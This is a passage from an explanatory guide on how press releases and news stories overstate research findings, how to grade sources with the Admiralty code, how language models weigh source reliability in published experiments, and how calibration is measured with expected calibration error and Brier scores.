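- **After an overstated release:** 92 × 0.81 = about 75 overstated stories.
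- **After any other release:** 169 × 0.18 = about 30 overstated stories.

About 75 of 105 overstated stories, or seven in ten, were based on overstated press releases. An assistant has to check stories against the paper itself, because most of these 75 would have agreed with their press releases.

The share of overstated stories that come from overstated releases depends on how common those releases are. If 13% of releases are overstated, as in early 2015, then of every 100 stories, 13 × 0.81 = 10.5 are overstated and come from an overstated release, while 87 × 0.18 = 15.7 are overstated and come from a release that wasn't. Only about four in ten overstated stories then come from an overstated release, and journalists introduced the overstatement in the other six. This assumes that the rates of 81% and 18% haven't changed, and that overstated releases lead to as many stories, on average,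 as other releases.

Strictly speaking, the 13% shouldn't be combined with the older rates, because it uses the narrower definition. Under that definition, 69% of stories overstated the study when the release did, and 16% did when it didn't. Those rates give 39%, still about four in ten.

The same figures help when the assistant has the news story but not the paper. In the two university samples, 39% and 49% of stories on correlational studies made stronger claims than the paper, as rated on the seven-point scale. If the assistant knows that the press release overstated the study, the probability that the story does too rises to about 80%. If it knows that the release was faithful, the probability falls to a little under 20%. Both samples are British and more than ten years old, so these figures are starting points, not current rates.

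### A randomised trial of press releases

Testing whether the wording of press releases affects the news requires changing the releases. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) did this in *Claims of causality in health news*, working with nine British press offices that sent them draft releases before publication. The trial covered 312 releases and 2,257 news stories.

The researchers randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups. In one group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, meaning "may" or "associated with" for observational studies and direct causal wording for experiments. In another, they suggested adding a sentence explaining whether the study could establish a cause. A third group got both suggestions, and the control group got a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse any of these changes.

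Adams and colleagues analysed the results in two ways. Their intention-to-treat analysis compared the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not a press office took the advice. Their as-treated analysis compared releases by what they contained when they went out.

| News stories with | Intention to treat: suggestion v none | As treated: present in release v absent |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% v 52% | 60% v 32% |
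| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% v 60% | 67% v 39% |
| A statement about causality | 15% v 10% | 20% v under 1% |

In the intention-to-treat analysis, only the difference in headlines was statistically significant. The effects were small mainly because the groups ended up publishing similar releases. Many press offices had already become more careful, and 82% of the main claims about observational studies were cautious without a suggestion from the researchers, compared with 91% with one. The offices also accepted only 60% of the suggestions for main claims and 41% of those for headlines.

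This could dilute an effect to roughly a quarter of its size. About 40% of the final releases included a statement about causality where the researchers had suggested one, compared with 17% of the others, a difference of 23 percentage points. If including a statement raises the share of stories with one by about 20 points, as in the as-treated analysis, the expected difference between the randomised groups is 0.23 × 20, or about 5 points. The trial found that difference, though its confidence interval also allows for no effect.

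The as-treated results are larger but lack the protection of randomisation. For example, press offices that write careful releases may also deal with more careful journalists. The trial therefore gives modest experimental support to the idea that journalists follow the wording of releases. It gives stronger support to the idea that caution doesn't reduce coverage, since 55% of releases made the news both with and without suggestions about wording.

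The bottom row of the table shows that even when a release explained what the study could show about causes, four out of five stories left that explanation out. An assistant should therefore treat the lack of a caveat in a news story as very weak evidence that the scientists had none.

### Journalists also tone findings down

Two large computer analyses suggest that an assistant should not mark down every science story by a fixed amount. In one, *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) asked trained readers to rate how certain scientific findings sounded, then taught a language model to predict the ratings. They applied the model to 6,586 findings that appeared both in a paper's abstract and in American news, and on average the news version sounded less certain. Journalists were more likely to be vague about numbers, for instance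 writing "roughly" where the abstract had an exact figure.

Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, extended the comparison to the full text of papers. They matched 1.1 million pairs of findings from 12,147 papers and 26,784 news stories. Journalists tended to lower both the certainty and the strength of findings from abstracts, but to raise both for findings from the sections where scientists discuss the limitations of their work.

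These results can be true alongside the Cardiff ones, partly because a sentence can become less certain while making a stronger causal claim. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The original study confidently reported a correlation between fathers talking to their adolescent children about weight and dieting and unhealthy ways of controlling weight. The retelling said that parents who talk to kids about their weight "could" cause eating disorders. This is less certain, but it changes a correlation into a possible cause and fathers into parents.

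The researchers also looked at different material. Sumner and colleagues examined the opening claims of stories about correlational health studies, where a causal verb is usually a mistake. Pei and Jurgens included experiments, where a causal verb may be accurate. The pair identified findings in news stories by searching for verbs such as "find" and "conclude", then matched them to abstracts by shared words. This method would miss a headline like "Naps prevent strokes", which has no such verb, and many claims that a journalist had freely reworded.

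Differences in certainty can't explain everything, because Wright and colleagues found that the strength of claims from abstracts fell as well. Averaging explains part of the rest. If most stories tone a finding down slightly and a large minority overstate it, the average can fall while overstatement remains common. Wührl and colleagues found such a mixture when they asked people with degrees in the relevant subjects to label 800 pairs of findings. News reports were more general than the paper in 42.5% of cases and less general in 28.5%. They were more certain in 33% and made a stronger causal claim in 14.2%.

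Measurement error may matter too. Wright and colleagues relied on a program to judge the strength of claims. *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (2021) introduced a method for this task, but it describes the task as still very challenging and advises caution in using the resulting models.

The finding about limitations sections makes sense if scientists put their most tentative results there. A journalist who picks up one of these results and drops the surrounding doubts will overstate it, even if they describe the main finding modestly. Wright and colleagues note that scientists may also simply write differently in different parts of a paper. In either case, an assistant that compares a story only with the abstract can miss the overstatement, since the claim may come from a later page where the paper expresses more doubt.

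#### A recent study that counts words

Press releases still seem to make stronger claims than the research in at least one field. Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, examined 61 releases from academic institutions about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease found in people with a history of repeated head impacts. They gave two points to words like "cause" and "prevent", one to words like "suggest" and "linked", and none to words like "associated", then averaged the points in each text. The release scored higher than the paper's abstract in 39 cases (64%), while eight releases were markedly more cautious than the abstract.

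The 64% isn't comparable with the Cardiff rates, because the method counts words regardless of what they refer to. It gives "increased" two points even in a phrase like "increased funding", and such a count can't distinguish "causes" from "does not cause". The release with the largest gap contained only one word from the list. The study is some evidence that the problem persists, but an assistant shouldn't judge a text by counting words.

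### Company and government releases

Readers can check a university press release about a study against the published paper, but when a company announces that a regulator has rejected its drug, there may be no public document to check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains such decisions in a complete response letter, which it long kept confidential.

In 2015, researchers with access to these letters compared 61 of them with the companies' announcements. *Public Rarely Knows Why FDA Rejects New Drugs* (Rapaport, 2015) reported that companies often announced nothing or left out most of the FDA's reasons. Pharmacy Times (2025) gives the figures. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and the releases reflected only 93 of the 687 statements in the letters (14%). Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, but only one of the corresponding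 releases mentioned this.

A scale of causal wording wouldn't detect this kind of distortion, because the companies misled readers by omission. When the Danish company Zealand Pharma announced a rejection in December 2024, it disclosed only that its application for the drug glepaglutide had not met the full requirements for evidence of efficacy and safety. Fierce Biotech's *Several concerning observations* reports that the FDA later published the full rejection letter. The application relied on a single late-stage trial, in which two doses a week had worked but one dose a week had not produced a statistically significant result.

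An assistant can now check many of these announcements against the FDA's own letters. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters from 2020 to 2024, and it later announced that it would release new ones promptly. It stopped in April 2026 after a drug company objected, but has since resumed, according to the consultancy RSM. Publication can also prompt a company to reveal more. PharmaVoice reports that when the FDA rejected Ascelia Pharma's imaging drug, the company at first said only that the agency wanted more clinical data and documentation. The FDA then posted its letter, which raised possible bias in how the company had re-evaluated its images, and days later Ascelia gave a more specific account.

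There seems to be no comparable study of government press releases. An assistant can still look for the document behind one, such as the statistical table, court ruling or text of the law, and check what the release leaves out. It should also separate the facts in a release from the department's self-praise. The FDA's July 2025 announcement contains both. Anyone can count the letters the agency published, but "radical transparency" is its own description of its policy.

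Without such a document, the assistant doesn't know how far the claim has been distorted. It can't estimate the distortion from the Cardiff percentages, because they describe how universities and journals present published research.

### Signs of distortion in a text

An assistant can look for the following signs of distortion in any news story or press release. None of them is proof, but each points to something specific to check.

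| Sign | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A causal verb for an observational study | Naps "cut" strokes | Whether the researchers assigned anyone to nap |
| A claim about people from laboratory work | "A pregnant woman's stress" in a study of rats | Which species or cells the researchers used |
| Advice to do what the study was about | "Take a nap after lunch" | Whether the paper recommends it, and for whom |
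| No limitations | Nothing about who else might differ | The paper's discussion and limitations sections |
| A wider group or outcome | "Fathers" become "parents"; fewer strokes become "better health" | Who took part and what the researchers measured |
| Absolute words | "Will", "completely", "guaranteed" | The margin of error and any exceptions |
| A relative figure alone | "A tenth fewer strokes" | How many people had strokes in each group |
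| Benefits without harms | A new drug with no side effects mentioned | All the outcomes of the trial, including the failures |
| A vague reason for an official decision | The regulator "requested more data" | The regulator's own letter or ruling |

The absolute words come from *RIGOURATE* (2026), which measures overstatement within scientific papers and found such words more often in the more overstated claims. The row on harms draws on a standard classification of misleading reporting. *Moderate to high levels of spin in studies*, a 2026 review of shoulder surgery research, applied that classification to published papers. The classification also includes claiming that a treatment works when the result was not statistically significant.

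Relative figures can be accurate and still give the wrong impression. If 10 in 1,000 people who don't nap have a stroke and 9 in 1,000 nappers do, the nappers' risk is a tenth lower, but the difference is only one person in 1,000. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a 2026 review, describes how journalists may adopt this framing from companies' marketing material, and patients then go to the doctor with exaggerated hopes.

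Some signs of distortion are easier to judge than others. With detailed instructions, the coders in the 2014 Cardiff study agreed on 91% of what they double-checked. Wührl and colleagues' raters agreed much less often about causality and generality, scoring about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An assistant can therefore be fairly confident that "cuts" is stronger than "linked to", but less confident that one paraphrase is broader or more sensational than another. It also needs to compare its own draft with the paper, since language models add overstatements too.

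A story that matches the paper may still claim too much. Bratton and colleagues looked at 168 papers based on correlational evidence and estimated that 40% already contained causal claims. If the nap researchers had written "naps cut strokes" in their abstract, the press office and the news agency could have copied it faithfully, and the claim would still go beyond what an observational study of 4,000 adults can show.

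## Judging how far to trust the source

Suppose an assistant traces a claim to a ministry spokesman and finds that every outlet quoted him correctly. It still has to decide how far to believe the ministry. Intelligence officers have the same problem, since many of their sources have reasons to mislead them, and they have a standard way of recording their judgment.

### The Admiralty code

NATO members use a system known as the Admiralty code to rate each item of intelligence with a letter and a number. The letter rates the source, largely on its history, and the number rates the information, largely on whether other evidence supports it. According to a wartime colleague, the British admiral John Godfrey devised the system when he ran the Naval Intelligence Division around the time of the Second World War.

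| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Impossible to judge | 6 | Impossible to judge |

Analysts rate the source and the information separately, so that a source's good reputation doesn't make a doubtful report look sound. AP's false alert about Russian missiles in Poland relied on one anonymous official, so an analyst might have given AP a B and the information a 6. Conversely, if a rumour site posts a court ruling that anyone can look up on the court's website, the source may deserve an E and the information a 1.

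Rating the source and the information separately also prevents double counting. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.2 before the report, and a source with this record is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the probability becomes 0.5. If an analyst rates the information higher because the source is good, and a reader then raises it again for the same reason, the odds become 0.25 × 4 × 4 = 4 and the probability rises to 0.8 without any new evidence.

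In the Admiralty Code, F means that a source's reliability can't be judged, and 6 means that a claim's truth can't be judged. An assistant needs these two grades especially often because it keeps finding pages from sites it knows nothing about. Treating those sites as unreliable would be a mistake, since an unfamiliar local newspaper may be excellent. The code doesn't assign percentages to its grades, so a B3 doesn't translate directly into a level of confidence.

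### What to ask about a source

A source can only be reliable about things it was in a position to know. The press office in the nap example can ask the researchers exactly what they did with their 4,000 adults, but it has no special knowledge of whether naps would protect anybody else. A grade therefore applies to a source for a particular type of claim, and the same press office might deserve a B on what the study did and a D on whether naps would protect other people.

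Track records are useful but easy to misread. AP issued 149 corrections in one month, so a count of admitted errors would rank it below a site that never corrects anything. A fair assessment compares a source's earlier reports with what later turned out to be true, whether or not the source admitted its mistakes. It should also cover the same subject as the claim, because an outlet that is accurate about football results may be careless about medicine.

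A source's interest in the outcome makes its statement less informative, though not necessarily false, because the source might have said the same thing anyway. If a ministry would announce that its policy had worked whether or not it had, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. A statement that hurts the speaker is stronger evidence because the speaker is less likely to make it if it's false. For example, a drug company has little reason to invent the news that its own trial failed, though it can still gain a lot by leaving things out, as companies did when the FDA rejected their drugs.

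The assistant also has to know whether the source did its own reporting or is repeating someone else's. An aggregator may reproduce AP's text perfectly, but it has no information beyond what AP reported, so the assistant has to judge the claim by the reliability of AP and its sources.

In the nap story, the press office can ask the researchers about their work, but it also wants coverage, and university press offices have often overstated the findings of correlational studies in their releases. It is a good source for who ran the study and how many people took part, but a much weaker one for what the study shows about strokes.

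### Whether models give more weight to reliable outlets

A model should revise its answer more when a reliable outlet contradicts it than when an unreliable one does. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) calls this source discernment and measures it in 13 models over nearly 670,000 trials.

Each trial began with a question that had a numeric answer, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984. After the model answered, the researchers told it that a named news site had given some other answer and asked it to answer again. They produced the site's supposed answer by multiplying the true value by a third, a half, one, two or three. They chose the sites from 132 that ranged from famous to obscure and from reliable to unreliable, and paired them with the numbers without regard to accuracy.

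The size of an update is the absolute difference between the model's two answers. Source discernment is the Spearman rank correlation between that size and the site's reliability rating, which measures how closely a ranking of the trials by update size matches a ranking by reliability. A score of 1 means the rankings match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed, with the model updating most for the least reliable sites.

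No model scored above 0.06. The researchers also compared pairs of trials with the same question and the same degree of error. The models made the larger update for the more reliable site 51% or 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, but both correlations were very small (0.07 and 0.03).

The measure probably accounts for part of the low score. Questions about large numbers tend to produce large updates whatever the source, and this noise pulls the correlation towards 0. The models also kept their first answer in about half of all trials, and the resulting ties pull the paired comparison towards 50%. But the same noise affects both correlations, so it doesn't explain why the one with popularity was higher. The experiment can't show how many errors poor source discernment causes, because reliable sites gave wrong numbers as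 often as unreliable ones did. A model with perfect discernment would have been no more accurate here, though it should be more accurate with real news.

These models are mostly old, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even the newest date from 2025. Among them, larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at source discernment. One explanation Ashkinaze and colleagues offer is that a model can reason about whether a number is plausible, but rating an outlet requires knowledge of that outlet that training may not supply.

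#### Rating a source and using the rating

A model's answers might not reflect a source's reliability because the model can't distinguish reliable outlets from unreliable ones, or because it can but doesn't use that distinction when it answers. To find out which, the researchers prompted the model to score the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to update more for reliable sites.

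The models' scores for the outlets were only moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with the published ratings. The models also followed their own scores loosely, even when they had just written them down and been instructed to act on them. Their updates had a correlation of 0.46 with those scores. Both problems contribute to the correlation of only 0.089 between the updates and the published ratings.

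Models still did better on source discernment with that prompt than with the plain one. A prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating also helped, but it made the models change their answers too readily and abandon more correct ones. Asking a model to check first whether its original answer was correct helped it keep correct answers. Step-by-step reasoning improved two accuracy measures but was not among the prompts that improved source discernment. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend adding such instructions to search-based assistants. This takes little effort, but on these figures it leaves most of the problem unsolved.

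### Knowing which source is better and being moved by it

It is hard to be sure what a model has learned about real outlets. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, avoided this problem by writing each source's record into the prompt. In their scenarios, two observers disagree about a fact, such as where something is. One observer was right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four. In separate requests, the researchers asked the model which observer had the better record and whose account it supported. Then they swapped the records and asked again.

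If one of the two versions must be true and nothing else favours either, a model should choose the version from the observer with the better record. A common way to estimate reliability from a short record is to add one success and one failure to it. This gives (7 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.8 for the first observer and (4 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.5 for the second. By this estimate, the second observer's reports are no better than chance, so the first observer's version has a 0.8 probability of being true. To be right as often as possible, the model should choose that version every time, and choose the second observer's version if the records are reversed.

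Zhang and colleagues define the swap effect as the change, in percentage points, in how often the model picks a version after the swap. A model that ignores the records scores 0, and one that always picks the version backed by the better record scores 100. The table gives results for six of the 13 models. Its last column shows how much a model's choice depended on whether agreeing reports had separate origins or a shared one.

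| Model | Identified the better record | Swap effect | Effect of separate origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 0.4 |

All six models could identify the more reliable source, but how often they followed it ranged from always to never. Asking a model which of two outlets is more reliable is therefore a poor test of whether it will rely on the better one.

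GPT-5.4 almost ignored the records but responded strongly to whether the reports were independent, so weak use of the records didn't always mean careless use of evidence. GPT-6 Sol did the reverse in this part of the experiment, but its choices shifted by 42 points in another part, where the researchers varied only whether two speakers drew on one observation or two. Some models responded to details irrelevant to the truth. Changing the order of the reports shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, while its swap effect was less than 1 point.

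GPT-6 Sol's perfect score suggests that newer models can overcome the weakness that Ashkinaze and colleagues found, at least when they are given the source's record, such as seven correct reports out of eight. Real news pages don't include such a record, so an assistant would have to supply that knowledge itself.

The researchers also tried to make three Qwen models use the records more. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the swap effect from 1 to 26 points in one model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and from 5 to 14 in another of the same size. Arranging the same facts as an orderly record made little further difference, but adding a rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both. None of these changes made the third model, which has 9 billion parameters, use the records more. For models like the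 two larger ones, then, an assistant's instructions should make it write down what it knows about each source immediately before it decides, and should include a rule for using that knowledge.

#### Ignoring a page that deserves no trust

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found a similar gap with whole documents. They generated pages about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of websites including Encyclopaedia Britannica, *The New York Times*, Reddit and a fan-fiction site. They gave each page a web address and prompted the models to disregard untrustworthy pages.

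In one task, only an untrustworthy page contained the answer, and the model was supposed to say that it didn't know. In another, a good page and a bad page gave different figures. The last task was to write a summary from a good page and a bad page without using anything from the bad one. This table shows the error rates when the bad page was fan fiction and the good page, if there was one, came from Britannica.

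| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction is the only page with an answer | 99.8% | 99.8% | 71% |
| Britannica and fan fiction disagree | 24% | 3% | 7% |
| Summary that should leave out the fan fiction | 30% | 49% | 7% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always preferred the encyclopaedia when the two sources conflicted, so it could tell the pages apart. But when it had only the fan fiction, it repeated the story's figure almost every time. This is worrying for obscure news claims, because an assistant may find just one page about them.

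In one summary, Gemini first noted that fan fiction is creative writing and needed caution, then drafted a sentence about possible grants, and finally named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story. The models were also worse at choosing between real news articles, where both pages looked like journalism. When a Reuters article and an article from an unreliable site disagreed on a detail the researchers had inserted, GPT-4o failed to give Reuters' version 29% of the time and Gemini 24%. Gemini often declined to answer such questions while explaining that Reuters was more trustworthy.

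The models in the test date from mid-2025 or earlier. The first task is also stricter than an assistant's job, because it counted any answer as an error. An assistant could give the figure and add that it comes from fan fiction.

### Repetition and famous names

Even a model that prefers better sources may drop that preference for a bad reason. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 downloadable models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model saw two tables about the same invented person, place or organisation, and the tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they named an invented source for each table.

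The models gave the most weight to government agencies, then to newspapers, and the least to private individuals and social media users. They also gave more weight to newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The researchers then paired a social media claim with a conflicting government claim and gave the social media claim extra support in different ways.

| Extra support for the social media claim | Average shift in preference |
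|---|---|
| The same account's table, shown twice | 30 points |
| A second account's identical table | 34 points |
| A second account, named above the same single table | 6 points |

A second person's agreement may be real evidence, but repeating a table adds none. Yet the models shifted five times as far for a repeated table as for an additional supporter. In both cases where the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the social media claim.

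Schuster and colleagues instructed the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This helped, but in most cases it didn't fully restore the models' original preferences. Retraining a small model worked better. So even if an assistant that searches the web favours official sources, it has little protection against a rumour that appears on ten pages unless the copies are removed or discounted first.

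A real outlet's reputation can also affect how a model judges its stories. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same content and different outlets' names, then asked which met higher journalistic standards. Several models had strong and consistent favourites. In a test with real articles, the choice depended largely on the outlet, and telling the models to disregard it had little effect.

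These preferences varied somewhat with the topic. When the same researchers had models choose between research papers, the models picked one from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the topic was health, but only 19% if it was computer vision. Models should weigh expertise by topic in this way. The effect was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover a wide range of topics.

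A model can also fail to recognise an outlet it normally favours. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred AP's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle on the social network X. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit a model's associations with an outlet by using a lookalike name. An assistant should therefore check that a page belongs to the outlet whose name it carries before relying on that outlet's record.

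### Something learned and something somebody said

News stories often cite unnamed sources, with phrases like "reports suggest" or "a source said". In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested whether models discount anonymous hearsay. Each item described a scene and asked how likely some statement about it was. The model then received one new sentence that made the statement more or less likely. In Jhang's opening example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly once you hear about a water-splashing festival nearby. One version introduced the new sentence with "Here is something else you learned" and the other with "Someone said that".

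Hearsay produced smaller updates in 13 of the 15 model set-ups, by 2 to 9 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol moved an average of 25.3 points in the expected direction when it had "learned" something and 19.9 when "someone said" it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 were 22.0 and 18.9.

It is hard to tell whether these discounts are too small, because there are no human figures to compare them with, but a simple model gives a rough idea. If a speaker is right with probability *q*, and the statement carries no information when the speaker is wrong, hearsay should move you *q* times as far as knowledge would. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the ratio is 19.9 / 25.3 = 0.79, which would be appropriate if an anonymous speaker were right about four times in five. That may be fair for a passer-by describing a street, but it would be far too generous for an anonymous claim about who fired a missile.

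Besides being discounted, hearsay made some updates go the wrong way. The share of estimates that moved against the new information rose from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 7.9% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and five other set-ups showed the same pattern. GPT-6.1 Sol also discounted hearsay unevenly, by 2.6 points when it supported the statement and by 8.2 when it counted against it. Jhang noticed this imbalance only after seeing the results, and not every model had it. An assistant that had it would be slow to lower its confidence when a second report contradicted the first.

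Turkish verbs traditionally take the past-tense ending *-di* for events the speaker witnessed or vouches for, and *-miş* for events the speaker inferred or heard about. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) asked 75 native speakers to finish sentences that each named an outside source. Some sources were trustworthy, such as a text message from the municipality about the water supply, and others were doubtful, such as the woman next door.

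All of this information was secondhand, so the traditional rule would favour *-miş* throughout. But among answers that used one of the two endings, 32% had *-miş* when the source was trusted and 48% when it was doubtful. People seem to use *-miş* partly to show how far they believe what they heard.

Ten language models did this weakly or inconsistently. The clearest case was Google's Gemma 3 27B. When asked for the past tense, it used *-miş* in 2% of usable answers for trusted sources and 15% for doubtful ones. That difference is in the right direction, but the model still presented the neighbour's claims as fact far more often than people did. Another model shifted significantly in the wrong direction in one test, and many answers from the weaker models were unusable. Most of the ten are small, so the results are weak evidence about leading models. But an assistant that describes past events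 in Turkish usually has to pick one of these endings, and a model that defaults to *-di* will make hearsay sound like firsthand knowledge.

### The dispute over outlet ratings

Several organisations publish reliability ratings of news outlets, and an assistant could look them up. This is practical, because an assistant has seconds to answer and can't investigate every site. Raters also tend to agree, which suggests that they are measuring something real. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a composite score that another team had calculated from several rating sets. The score is the first principal component, the weighted combination that captures as much as possible of the variation across the sets. A composite depends less on any one rater's quirks.

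Agreement among raters of news outlets deserves the same scrutiny as agreement among newspapers. If the raters apply similar standards, read the same language and come from the same few countries, their errors are probably correlated, and five ratings may provide little more evidence than one or two. An outlet that publishes in Finnish or Swahili may have no rating at all. A careless assistant might then treat it as unreliable, when the correct grade is F, meaning that its reliability cannot be judged. Models tend to favour popular outlets, which would make this worse.

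Research on models has the same limits. Schuster and colleagues worked only in English and partly with American conventions, such as the names of American newspapers, and they expect that the order of trust may differ in other languages. They also reject the idea of a perfect ranking for every context, because powerful interests can capture an institution and people on the margins may know more about their own situation than officials do. They cite an early credibility experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more believable about atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A ranking that always put newspapers above individuals would have wrongly placed *Pravda* first.

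Ratings are also politically contested. Khan and colleagues found that models' preferences for particular outlets help to explain why earlier studies found a left-leaning skew in the news that models recommend. A user who distrusts the raters will reasonably object if an assistant applies their ratings without saying so.

An assistant can instead judge each report by the documents, witnesses or data it cites. This works in any language and for outlets that nobody has rated. It would also have flagged AP's missile alert, which an assistant relying on the agency's excellent reputation would have missed.

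Seeing an outlet's name may make it harder for models to judge how far to trust a source. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed models screenshots of news articles and changed only the name at the top of the page. When they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the source was credible and trustworthy, its typical probability of "yes" ranged from over 99% for *The New York Times* to about 1% for the *National Enquirer*. Its ranking of eight British and American outlets closely matched ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, though unlike the site, it placed the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*.

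The researchers then compared well-sourced and badly sourced versions of the same articles, and the outlet's name had about 1.8 times as much influence as the evidence. This is less surprising than it sounds, because they asked about the source, not the article, and one weak story doesn't make a good newspaper bad. An assistant should judge the report separately from the outlet, or it will base both judgments on the outlet's name.

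Judging a claim by its stated basis can fail because a dishonest site can invent a document or a witness. The outlet's record helps show how likely the basis is to be real. Suppose a newspaper describes its sources faithfully 98% of the time, and anonymous officials are right about this sort of event 70% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that an official really made the claim and was right is 0.98 × 0.70, or about 0.69. For a site that is faithful only half the time, the chance is 0.35. Even a newspaper that always described its sources faithfully would reach only 0.70, because its faithfulness doesn't make the official more likely to be right.

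A rough rating is useful because it separates outlets that invent things from outlets that don't. Finer distinctions matter little here, though people argue about them most. Once the assistant knows that an outlet describes its sources honestly, it learns more by asking how the official it quotes could have known.

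## Settling on a confidence level

After an assistant traces the nap claim and judges its source, it still has to decide how confident to be, and it can easily become confident about the wrong statement.

### The probabilities inside one claim

A relayed claim involves at least three probabilities: that the source said it, that the underlying study or document supports it, and that it is true. The figures in this table are illustrative.

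| Statement | Probability | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The university said that naps may cut the risk of stroke | 0.99 | Did the university really say that? |
| The study supports a link between naps and fewer strokes | 0.95 | What did the researchers find? |
| Naps prevent strokes | 0.2 | Do naps prevent strokes? |

The 0.95 leaves some room for errors in the data. It applies only to the link, and the probability that this study justifies the word "prevent" is close to zero. The 0.2 is low mainly because the study was observational.

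A user who asks whether naps prevent strokes wants to know how likely that claim is to be true, which might be, say, 0.2. An assistant that has just verified the quotation and the number of participants in a news report may carry that certainty over to the claim itself, and so answer with a confidence that applies only to the details it checked.

Multiplying the three figures together would also be wrong. The 0.2 already reflects doubts about the study, and naps might prevent strokes even if this study were worthless. Suppose the probability that naps prevent strokes is 0.2 if the study's finding is sound and 0.1 if it isn't. The overall probability is then 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.195, or about 0.2. Removing every doubt about the finding would raise it by only half a percentage point. So further checks on the press release would hardly change the answer, while a randomised trial of napping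 could change it a great deal.

The gap between the three figures depends on the claim. They are nearly the same when a minister's office announces that she has resigned, because the office would know. But when a company says that its unpublished trial succeeded, an assistant can be sure of the quotation while having very little evidence for the rest.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were true. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

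Expected calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |average confidence in bin *b* − share true in bin *b*|

Here *n* is the number of answers, *n*ᵦ is the number in bin *b*, and Σ means adding up over the bins.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = (1 / *n*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

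Lower is better on both measures. In this example, three assistants rate ten claims, half of which are true. Four of the five claims with good evidence are true, and one of the five with poor evidence is true.

| Assistant | Says for the well-supported five | Says for the poorly supported five | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never commits itself | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
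| Follows the evidence | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Exaggerates | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The assistant that never commits itself is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help users tell true claims from false ones. The Brier score measures this as well as calibration, so this assistant has the worst Brier score of the three, worse even than the assistant that exaggerates. A tester therefore needs to look at both columns.

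The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so an assistant gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting its real belief. If it believes a claim with probability 0.2, saying 0.2 gives an expected score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, while saying 0.5 gives 0.25 and saying 0 gives 0.20. Rewarding honest reports also makes such scores attractive for training. Expected calibration error is not a proper scoring rule, and its value depends on where the bins begin and end. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by the Brier score partly for that reason.

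### How a good average hides a bad class

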